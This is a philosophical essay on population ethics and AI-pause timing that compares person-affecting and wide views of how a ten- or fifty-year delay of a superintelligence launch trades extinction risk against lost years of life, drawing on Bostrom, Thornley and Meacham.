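The 6.0-point figure under the outcome-by-outcome rule assumes that if AI would be safe to launch in 2030, it would also be safe to launch in 2040. This is plausible if the danger depends on how hard the alignment problem is, because if the methods of 2030 are good enough, later and better ones should be too. But a different company or government might launch a different system in 2040, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

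At the opposite extreme, the success of one launch would be independent of the success of the other. A later-born child who would have been born into safety without a pause would then face the full 2040 risk. The break-even point under the outcome-by-outcome rule would rise from 6.0 points to 7.6. This matches the result of Thomas's wide, hard view, because both now compare 1.07 billion children who are safe without the pause with the same number who face the risk in 2040. The true relationship between the launches is probably somewhere between the two extremes. The lost-life and if-born rules give the same results either way, since they use only the overall risk at each date.

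Suppose a bad launch kills everyone ten years later rather than at once. All the children due between 2030 and 2040 are then born before the catastrophe, even without the pause. None of their roles stays empty, so the three rules agree about them. Counting the living, the early-born and the later-born together, the pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by a little over five percentage points. But the rules now disagree about the children due between 2040 and 2050, as they did before about the later-born. With the pause these children are all born, because the catastrophe cannot come until 2050, and without it they are born only if the 2030 launch succeeds.

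The calculations assume that a life is worth living even if a catastrophe ends it in childhood. The later-born children who die in 2040 will be about five on average. Most of us think that a happy child who dies at five has had a good life, though one that was much too short. If we thought otherwise, the asymmetry would give us a reason not to create her, and the outcome-by-outcome rule would count her life against the pause. But this would have little effect on the totals. At a 14 per cent risk, we should expect about 180 million such lives. Even if each were bad enough to cancel out fifty good years, they would add only 9 billion years to the total counted against the pause and raise the break-even point by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

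## Why count the children of the next decade and not all later generations?

The ten-year example leaves out everyone due after January 2040. With or without the pause, those people will exist only if a launch goes well, and they could vastly outnumber us. If a wide view counts a child due in 2035, ignoring one due in 2045 or the year 3000 seems to need a justification. Whether there is one depends again on empty roles.

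### If an empty role is a loss

Suppose that after a successful launch about 130 million children are born each year, roughly as many as now, and that each can expect to live 1,400 years. Someone due after 2040 is born into the same kind of world under either policy, so the pause costs her nothing. Under the lost-life rule, which gives an empty role a value of zero, she gains 14 years of expected life for each percentage point of risk that the pause removes, because her role is less likely to stay empty. Including such people leaves the total loss from the pause at 672 billion years but increases the gain:

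| Count everyone due before | Further children counted | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | none | 5.1 points |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 4.5 points |
| 2140 | 13 billion | 2.1 points |
| 3040 | 130 billion | 0.34 points |
| 12040 | 1.3 trillion | 0.04 points |

People who live for 1,400 years might have far fewer children, since otherwise the population would eventually pass 180 billion. With a tenth as many births, the figure would take a thousand years instead of a hundred to fall to 2.1 points, but it would keep falling, and the lost-life rule gives no point at which to stop counting generations.

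*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) applies this reasoning to the view that adds up everyone's welfare. Bostrom estimates that our supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. Every second's delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A short delay loses only a tiny fraction of what there is to gain, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

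Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, objects that an AI takeover is not like an asteroid strike. If the AIs that replaced us had lives worth living, the galaxies would not go to waste, and someone who adds up welfare would need a reason to prefer human lives to theirs. He is right that the 2003 argument's application to AI depends on an assumption about what would come after us. The table makes the same assumption by treating every role as empty after a catastrophe.

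Anyone who uses the lost-life rule to count a child due in 2035 therefore needs a separate reason for excluding children born after 2040. Without one, they end up close to the view that we should minimise extinction risk almost regardless of the harm to living people, which is what person-affecting views were meant to avoid.

### If an empty role is not a loss

Under the other rules, later generations don't affect the result, so no cutoff is needed. For a child due in 2045, the outcome-by-outcome rule compares prospects only where both launches succeed, and there she can expect 1,400 years under either policy. The if-born rule and Thomas's averages also compare 1,400 years with 1,400. The difference is zero for her and for everyone due after her, so the break-even points of 6.0, 8.0 and 7.6 stay the same however far ahead we count.

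Under these rules, only children born before the paused launch count. A child due in 2035 counts because the pause changes what it is like to be born that year, since she has to wait for the cures and live through the launch.

On Thomas's soft version, extra good lives can justify a choice but not require it. A pause is still required only if it cuts the risk by more than 7.6 points. But the threshold below which a pause is wrong drops from 5.1 points to almost zero, because all the later generations can now help to justify it. A government may then choose nearly any ten-year pause that makes AI safer, but it may also decline most of them.

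Later generations can be left out of the comparison only if they would fare equally well under both policies. Suppose a pause led to a better-run world and made life after the launch 1 per cent better. For the people expected to be born in the thousand years after 2040, that would be worth about 1,460 billion years of life, more than twice what everyone else would lose from the pause if the risk doesn't fall. A pause that left authoritarian states in control, as Amodei fears, could do as much harm.

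A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper raised a worse possibility, that AI obedient to a powerful few could keep huge numbers of people in permanent servitude. Under the procreation asymmetry, every generation living in such a future would count against a hurried launch that made it more likely.

The last part of *Astronomical Waste* discusses what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. For her, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. If nobody now alive could live to see the galaxies settled, extinction would cut about forty years from each of the six billion lives in progress when the paper was written. Bostrom thought this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, very important but not overriding. He also thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in our lifetimes below 1 per cent. With such a breakthrough,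 some people now alive might enjoy life in the settled galaxies for perhaps billions of years, and even a small chance of that could matter more than everything else. She should therefore want humanity both to survive and to settle the galaxies soon, while someone who adds up all welfare should choose safety whenever the two goals conflict.

Bostrom allowed that future people's welfare could matter in principle, but he left everyone not yet conceived out of this calculation because of the non-identity problem. A wide view rejects that reason. It can still leave out people born after both launch dates, but only because they would be equally well off either way.

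### A fifty-year pause

A longer pause means that more people are born before the horizon. Suppose the pause moves the launch from 2030 to 2080. On UN projections, about 6.5 billion children would be born in those fifty years, and about 10.3 billion people would be alive at the end. Perhaps 6.1 billion of them, or three in five, would have been born during the pause. The other 4.2 billion would be those still living from 2030, about half of the 8.5 billion people alive that January.

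A constant death rate would be badly wrong over such a long period, so we can use these survival figures directly. Suppose that people alive in 2030 live for 38 of the fifty years on average and half of them reach the launch. Suppose that children born during the wait live for 24 years before the launch on average and 94 per cent of them reach it. If the pause removes all the danger, someone alive in 2030 can expect

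38 + 0.5 × 1,400 = 738 years

Without the pause, she can expect 1,120 years at a 20 per cent risk, so for her the pause is a terrible bargain. It could be worthwhile for people alive in 2030 only if an immediate launch were much more dangerous. The table shows how dangerous it would have to be:

| Who counts | Risk in 2030 at which a perfectly safe launch in 2080 is worth the wait |
|---|---|
| People alive in 2030 | 47% |
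| Later-born children too, lost-life rule | 29% |
| Later-born children too, outcome-by-outcome rule or Thomas's wide, hard view | 49% |
| Later-born children too, if-born rule | 51% |

Adding 6.5 billion people hardly changes the answer, except under the lost-life rule. A child born during a pause that makes AI completely safe can expect about 1,340 years of life, compared with 1,400 for a child born after a successful launch in 2030. The child born during the pause has little at stake compared with a fifty-year-old, who would probably be dead by 2080.

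The rules disagree much more if some danger remains. If the risk would be 80 per cent in 2030 and the pause halves it, people alive in 2030 gain 178 years each, or about 1,510 billion years in total. The outcome-by-outcome rule subtracts 78 billion for the later-born children, and Thomas's wide, hard view subtracts 762 billion, so the pause is still right under both. The if-born rule subtracts 3,812 billion and forbids the pause, because it again leaves out the chance that the 2030 launch fails.

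Bostrom rarely finds waits this long to be best. In his basic table, which uses the higher death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, only one combination gives a best wait of more than fifty years: a 99 per cent initial risk that falls by a thousandth of its value each year. The best wait is then 58 years, after which the risk is still about 93 per cent. It is so long because people have little reason to hurry a launch that will almost certainly kill them.

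If we discount future years at 3 per cent, the same combination gives a wait of 825 years. At the model's death rate, about nine people out of the 8.3 billion now alive would live to see the launch. Everyone else alive then would have been born during the wait, and their interests would not have counted in choosing the date.

### Greater certainty about the near future

We can be surer that there will be children in 2035 than in 2535, but that is not enough to justify stopping at ten years. A wide view that handles risk already gives the earlier children more weight, because it multiplies what happens to people by how likely it is. Suppose that, even after a successful launch, humanity faced a 0.08 per cent chance each year of dying out in some other way, which is the pessimistic figure used earlier for other man-made dangers. We should then still expect about 1,250 years of births, or more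 than 160 billion people. Under the lost-life rule, counting them would bring the fall in risk needed for a ten-year pause below 0.3 points.

A stricter approach would count only children who are certain to exist. This would add a condition to a wide view and exclude the children it was meant to include. Only the early-born children would count, and the break-even point for the ten-year pause would return to 5.8 points.

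### Caring about our own children

Bostrom grants that an old person who would gain from an early launch might prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. But a young person with time to wait might want to hurry for the sake of his parents, and Bostrom concludes that these concerns roughly cancel. He finds a slight case for waiting if we give priority to people who are worse off, because the old then count for more and most of the people they care about are younger than they are.

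The argument works well for adults but less well for babies. If everyone has about the same number of people who care about them, everyone's interests gain the same extra weight and the break-even point doesn't change. But a two-year-old in 2030 has parents who care intensely about her survival, while she has no opinion about how soon they should get treatment for ageing.

Suppose we count each early-born child's years three times, once for her own sake and once for each parent, and give no extra weight to anyone else. The reduction in risk needed for the living and the early-born then drops from 5.8 points to 5.5. If four grandparents also care as much as the parents do, it drops to 5.0.

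Parents' concern for children they have not yet conceived is an addition to a wide view. If a couple who hope to have a child in 2035 die in 2030, they lose that hope, and even a necessitarian can count their loss without counting the child. A wide view counts the child because of how her own life would go, and would do so even if nobody had wanted her. Parental concern does favour a near horizon, since people tend to care more about their grandchildren than about descendants ten generations away.

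### What living people want for the future

In the public discussion under Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Bostrom repeated that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours hurrying. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis from the impersonal perspective, which he had left for another time.

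It could also belong in his own analysis. If a living person wants humanity to survive, extinction frustrates her wish, and a person-affecting view that gives weight to people's goals can count that as bad for her. Someone else in the discussion made this point, using the paper's critic Oliver Habryka as the example. On this approach, the weight of later generations depends on how much living people care about them, not on how many there might be.

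Even modest concern for later generations could make a large difference. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the ten-year example, a pause that doesn't lower the risk shortens each living person's life expectancy of 1,120 years by 76.5 years, or about 7 per cent. People willing to give up a tenth to make extinction less likely would therefore accept the pause however little it reduced the risk.

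Habryka goes further, comparing planning for society on Bostrom's assumptions to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing others to do it. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also denies that governments care only about the living, since they plan climate policy decades ahead and expect to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He is confident that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

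Bostrom replied that governments still act more as if they were trying to benefit their existing citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible people. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population, and they leave their debts to the next generation. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks governments give every future person equal weight, but Habryka says he doesn't think they do. Another participant cited a survey in which people asked plainly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad.

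The infertility example is a good test of whether empty roles matter, because nobody in it dies early. If empty roles don't matter, the only losses are to the living, such as the grief of couples who wanted children and the hardship of growing old with no one younger to help. If we think the infertility would be terrible even without those losses, we have a reason to doubt the neutrality principle. But that would be a reason to care about all later generations, not the children of the next decade in particular.

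Barnett sided with Bostrom in the discussion and would go further. He thinks we should usually do what benefits the billions of people alive today, "or people who will soon exist", instead of speculating about what might happen in millions of years. He finds it ghastly to treat the living as a rounding error because there are so many potential people. He thinks a pause would probably gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress.

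Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on a low risk. At the death rates used here, a ten-year pause that removed all the danger would benefit people now alive only if the risk in 2030 were above 7 per cent. Adding the early-born and later-born children puts the threshold between 6.1 and 7.1 per cent, depending on the rule. So if the risk is below about 6 per cent, Barnett is right about a ten-year pause, both for the living and for people who will soon exist. But he has given any risk below 15 per cent as an example of one low enough to favour speed. At 15 per cent, the pause would benefit people now alive if it cut the risk by 6.4 percentage points, less than half the total.

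Barnett doesn't explain why people who will exist soon should count for more than people who will exist later. A wide view can give him a reason, at least where extinction is the only thing at stake. The pause changes the lives of people born before the delayed launch, but people born afterwards would fare the same with or without it.

Häggström wants Bostrom's conclusions kept away from policymakers. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom's treatment of our concern for others covers only people alive today, which leaves out his own concern for later generations. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the impersonal one to a future that may never arrive. Bostrom has said in the discussion that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but that it may be one component of a better view and is worth working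 out.

Häggström suspects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to a thousand. He offers no survey to support this, though it is plausible that many people place a much lower value on a very long life than the one used in the model. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and he concedes that this may be asking too much.

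A requirement of consent also adds to a wide view, since it concerns who may take the decision and not how people will fare. Unborn children can't consent to a pause or to a launch, so they would have to rely on the concern of people who can vote. A majority might also refuse a launch at a risk of 3 per cent, even though waiting ten years would shorten the expected lives of both the voters and their children, and Häggström's principle would let them refuse.

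## Do the verdicts hold when the pause is decided year by year?

A ten-year pause that begins in 2030 will be reconsidered many times, because governments change, treaties come up for review, and each year somebody will ask whether it is time to launch. At each review, the children born since the last one will be existing people. Anyone who counts only existing people will therefore count a different group each time, so their verdict can change even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

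### A new generation at each review

By the end of a ten-year pause, about one in seven people alive will have been born during it, and these children gain more from waiting than older people do.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent in 2030 and falls by one percentage point a year until 2040. After that it falls by only 0.68 points a year, because researchers have already solved the easier problems. Everybody knows this in 2030, when a government works out the best launch date for the people then alive. By 2040 the survivors will be ten years older, and about 0.87 per cent of them will die each year. (This assumes that the death rate for the whole population is still 0.8 per cent and that the children born during the pause die at half that rate.) With the risk at 10 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile for the survivors only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.71 points.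 Waiting would lower the risk by only 0.68 points, so the government plans to launch in January 2040.

In January 2040, the government repeats the calculation for everyone then alive. The children bring the average death rate down to 0.8 per cent, so a fall of 0.65 points in the risk is now enough to justify waiting, and the government waits. It waits again the next year and, if the average death rate stays the same, doesn't launch until 2046, when the risk is just under 6 per cent. All its predictions about AI have come true, but the people for whom it made the original plan each lose about four years of expected life through the extra delay.

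The plan changes because a fixed group grows older and has less and less reason to wait, while new births keep the living population young. The world's population is also ageing, but more slowly, so the real postponement would probably be shorter than six years.

A necessitarian's verdict changes in the same way, because she counts a child only when no remaining option would prevent that child from existing. In 2027, she would require a ten-year pause to cut the risk by at least 5.9 points. By 2030, the early-born children exist whatever we do, so 5.8 points are enough.

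It isn't irrational to change a plan when new people arrive. Parents of three plan differently from parents of two. But parents who know a third child is on the way usually take that child into account already.

Bostrom describes a similar way a pause might never end, though he has in mind the people with influence over the launch, not newborns. If these people are never very old or very sick, it may always suit them to wait a few more decades. By then, "a new cohort may have taken their place with its own reasons for delay". Procrastination could have the same effect. A government could keep putting off the launch, like someone who has resolved to swim but stands at the edge of cold water thinking "not yet". But the change of cohort could prolong a pause even if nobody procrastinated. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent an endless delay in most cases. He worries more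 about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over the date.

### Wide views from one year to the next

In 2030, a wide view already counts the child who will be born in 2035. Whether her birth changes the verdict depends on how the view treats roles that a catastrophe would leave empty.

The if-born rule stays consistent when the pause is decided year by year. It counts the child in favour of an early launch before her birth, and in favour of waiting after her birth whenever the fall in risk outweighs her small chance of dying in the meantime. But the rule takes both effects into account from the beginning. The ten results of comparing each launch year with the next, from 2030 to 2040, add up to the result of comparing 2030 with 2040 directly.

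The lost-life rule is also steady, as long as it counts the same roles throughout. A horizon that always lies ten years ahead would break this condition. In 2030 it includes children due before 2040, and in 2040 those due before 2050. Each new group stands to gain from a lower risk, so a government using such a horizon would keep finding new reasons to wait, much like one that counts only existing people. To avoid this, the government would have to fix the end date or count all later generations from the start.

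The outcome-by-outcome rule can justify each year of a pause but not the pause as a whole. Suppose the risk falls by 0.58 points every year from 2030 to 2040 and then stops falling. At the constant death rates used in the ten-year example, the rule justifies a one-year delay if it cuts the risk by about 0.56 points, so it justifies each of the ten delays. But the whole pause cuts the risk by only 5.8 points, and the rule requires 6.0.

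This happens because the rule treats the child of 2035 differently before and after her birth. When we compare launching in 2030 with launching in 2040, the extra safety does not count for her. Once she is five, she exists whether we launch that year or the next, so any fall in risk counts for her in full. As a result, each launch date is better than the one before, yet the first is better than the last. Under this rule, a government must reject a ten-year treaty if it votes once, but approve all ten one-year extensions if it votes every year.

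Thomas's wide, hard view does better in this example. The yearly break-even values add up to about 7.6 points, the same as for the pause as a whole, although the two methods weight the children slightly differently.

### Amy, Bobby and two levers

Thornley (2024) argues in the working paper *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that every wide view has trouble with choices made in stages.

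Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, whose life will be barely good, at a welfare level of 1. Pulling the right one prevents us from creating Bobby, whose life would be wonderful, at level 100. In One-Shot Non-Identity, the levers are tied together, so we must pull both or neither. We are then choosing between Amy and Bobby. On any wide view we must choose Bobby, so it is wrong to pull both levers.

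In Two-Shot Non-Identity, the levers are separate. We make a final decision about the left lever and then decide about the right one, so we could end up with Amy, Bobby, both or neither. Thornley argues as follows:

1. Whether someone has tied the levers together makes no moral difference. Pulling both is therefore still wrong.
2. It is not wrong to pull the left lever. Doing so creates someone with a good life and leaves us free to create Bobby as well.
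3. If we have pulled the left lever, it must therefore be wrong to pull the right one.
4. Whether it is wrong to pull the right lever does not depend on our past choices. It is therefore wrong even if we never created Amy.

If we may not pull the right lever, we have to create Bobby. But on person-affecting views, we are never required to create a happy person when other things are equal. Supporters of these views must therefore reject the first, second or fourth step.

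If we reject the first, we are permitted to pull the levers one after the other but not both together, even though doing it in two steps rather than one makes no difference to Amy or Bobby.

If we reject the second, we must say that it is wrong to create Amy, presumably because we might later fail to create Bobby. Couples would then have to put off having children until they could give a child the best life they would ever be able to provide. This is even harder to accept if Amy's life would be at level 99.

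Rejecting the fourth makes our duties depend on our history. If a friend asked us whether she should have a child, we would need to know about the children she already had. If one of them had a worse life than the new child would have, she would be obliged to have the new one. Our history can also make it wrong to have a child. Suppose we could have created someone at level 101 and decided not to. Decades later, it would be wrong to create Bobby at level 100, although his life would be wonderful and we would be free to create nobody.

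Thornley credits Olle Risberg with the reply that tying the levers together removes the options of creating both people or neither, and that perhaps we may create Amy alone only when those options are open. Thornley answers with a case of four buttons, which create Amy, Bobby, both or neither. All the options are open here, so Risberg's reply implies that we may press the button for Amy even when the button for Bobby is right beside it, which is hardly in the spirit of a wide view.

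A commenter in the online discussion suggested that we must not follow a plan that ends with Amy and no Bobby while we can still bring about a future with Bobby and no Amy. Once Amy exists, that future is out of reach, and we may decline to create Bobby. The commenter compared this to a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who can read faces perfectly will take him to town only if he is going to pay on arrival, so the hitchhiker needs to commit to paying before the journey. Likewise, we should commit to creating Bobby before we create Amy. If we didn't, that was our mistake, and we do nothing further wrong by not creating Bobby.

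Thornley answered that the hitchhiker should commit himself because it is best for him, but our committing to create Bobby would not be better for Amy. If it would be better for Bobby, then existing must be better for him than not existing, and we would seem to have a duty to create him even if creating Amy had never been an option. Some people may also be unable to commit themselves, and for them the verdict would again depend on past choices or on whether the levers are tied together. The commenter replied that the commitment is better for people in the wide sense, whoever they turn out to be, and saw nothing wrong with our duties depending on which futures we can still reach.

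The commenter has a point about the levers. Pulling both has different effects from pulling the right-hand one after Amy exists, so the verdicts can reasonably differ. But under this reply, people who plan badly are later allowed to do things that careful planners are not. In the example where the risk falls by 0.58 points a year, a government that thinks only about the coming year will keep waiting until 2040. A government that looks ahead will see that its successors would extend the pause every year, so its choice is between 2030 and 2040. Under the outcome-by-outcome rule, it must then launch at once.

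### What narrow views have to accept

Narrow views avoid the problem of the two levers because they allow us to create Amy instead of Bobby even when someone has tied the levers together. Thornley argues against them with a different case, Expanded Non-Identity, in which we can create Amy at level 1, Bobby at level 100, or both at level 10. A supporter of a narrow view must say which of these options are permissible.

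If we may still create Amy alone at level 1, we may choose an outcome that is worse for her than one in which she and Bobby both have good, equal lives. If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add one person with a mediocre life, which even someone who simply adds up welfare would forbid.

The remaining possibility is that we must create Bobby alone. But when the only options were Amy alone and Bobby alone, a narrow view allowed either. Adding the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry.

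The change is hard to explain by saying that Amy now has a complaint because she could have been better off. If we create Bobby, Amy never exists, so we can hardly be required to create him for her sake.

Thornley concludes that we should give up neutrality altogether and that governments should do more to prevent human extinction. Someone who still finds neutrality more plausible than the steps of the argument can instead accept one of these drawbacks.

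### When a permanent ban is on the table

Meacham's theory is a wide view, but it too allows an extra option to change the verdict on the others. Suppose we know that any launch will kill everyone. One old man represents the living, and one child, due in 2031, represents the next generation. A ten-year pause would let the old man die naturally and give the child nine good years before the launch. A permanent ban would save the child but spoil the old man's last years. (Bostrom lists a recession and an oppressive system of enforcement among the ways a pause could go badly.) We can give their lives these illustrative values:

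| | Old man | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2030 | +9 | never born |
| Pause until 2040 | +10 | +5 |
| Permanent ban | +8 | +9 |

If a ban is impossible, launching leaves the old man one unit below his peak and pausing harms nobody, so we must pause. If a ban is possible, the child's peak rises to +9, so pausing does 4 units of harm. The ban does 2, because it leaves the old man two units below his peak, and launching still does only 1. Adding the option of a ban therefore means that we must launch and kill everyone, even though we are not allowed to choose the ban itself.

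Meacham accepts that his theory depends on the menu of options and gives two defences. The first, from Melinda Roberts, is that a full description of an outcome includes the options people had. A launch when a ban was possible is then a different outcome from a launch when it wasn't, so the theory can judge them differently without being inconsistent. Meacham admits that this makes the demand for consistency empty, since no outcome could appear on two menus, and for the sake of argument he doesn't rely on this defence.

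His second defence is that we cannot keep some very natural judgements without this dependence. Take three possible populations, none of whom exist yet:

- A has ten people at +10.
- B has ten people at +10 and ten more at +5.
- C has twenty people at +9.

Between A and B, either seems permissible. Between B and C, we should choose C, and between A and C, we should choose A. Now suppose all three are available. If each judgement had to hold regardless of the other options, C would rule out B, and A would rule out C. But A would be permissible only if B was, so A would be wrong too, and no option would be permissible. Meacham's theory agrees with all three pairwise judgements and selects A when all the options are available.

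This shows that any theory that agrees with all three judgements, and always leaves us a permissible option, must sometimes let an option's permissibility depend on which other options are available. It doesn't show that every such change of verdict is acceptable. Meacham would warn us against assuming that the launch is wrong here simply because it was wrong when there was no ban. Our case against the launch doesn't need that assumption, because the launch is worse than the pause for the old man, who is the only person who exists if we launch, and the pause also gives a child a life worth living.

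Meacham discusses a case with a similar structure. We can create nobody, create two people at +5 and +10, or create the same two at +6 and +9. Creating either pair does one unit of harm, because one person could have had one unit more. We must therefore create nobody, although both people would have good lives in either case. Meacham thinks this seems odd only because we are tempted to reason from the choices with two options. He compares it with a case where the pairs are at +5 and +10, or at +10 and +20, and where it seems right that adding the better pair makes it wrong to create the worse one.

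But Thornley points out that parents expecting twins face a choice like the first case. No matter how they divide their time and money, one twin could have done better under a different division. Meacham's pairing rule helps if the possible divisions are mirror images, because it pairs the better-off twin in one with the better-off twin in the other. It doesn't help if the divisions are unequal in different ways, as when one gives the twins +5 and +10 and the other gives them +6 and +9.

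The verdict on a ban also depends on when it becomes available. In Meacham's theory, a person's peak depends on the options open at the time of the choice, and anyone already born can be paired only with herself. Suppose no ban is possible in 2030, so we pause, and by 2036 the old man has died and the child is five. Launching then or in 2040 would cut short the life of the child, who now exists under every option, while a ban would harm nobody. Under this theory, we must therefore launch at once and kill everyone if a workable ban is ready in 2030, but adopt the ban if it is not ready until 2036.
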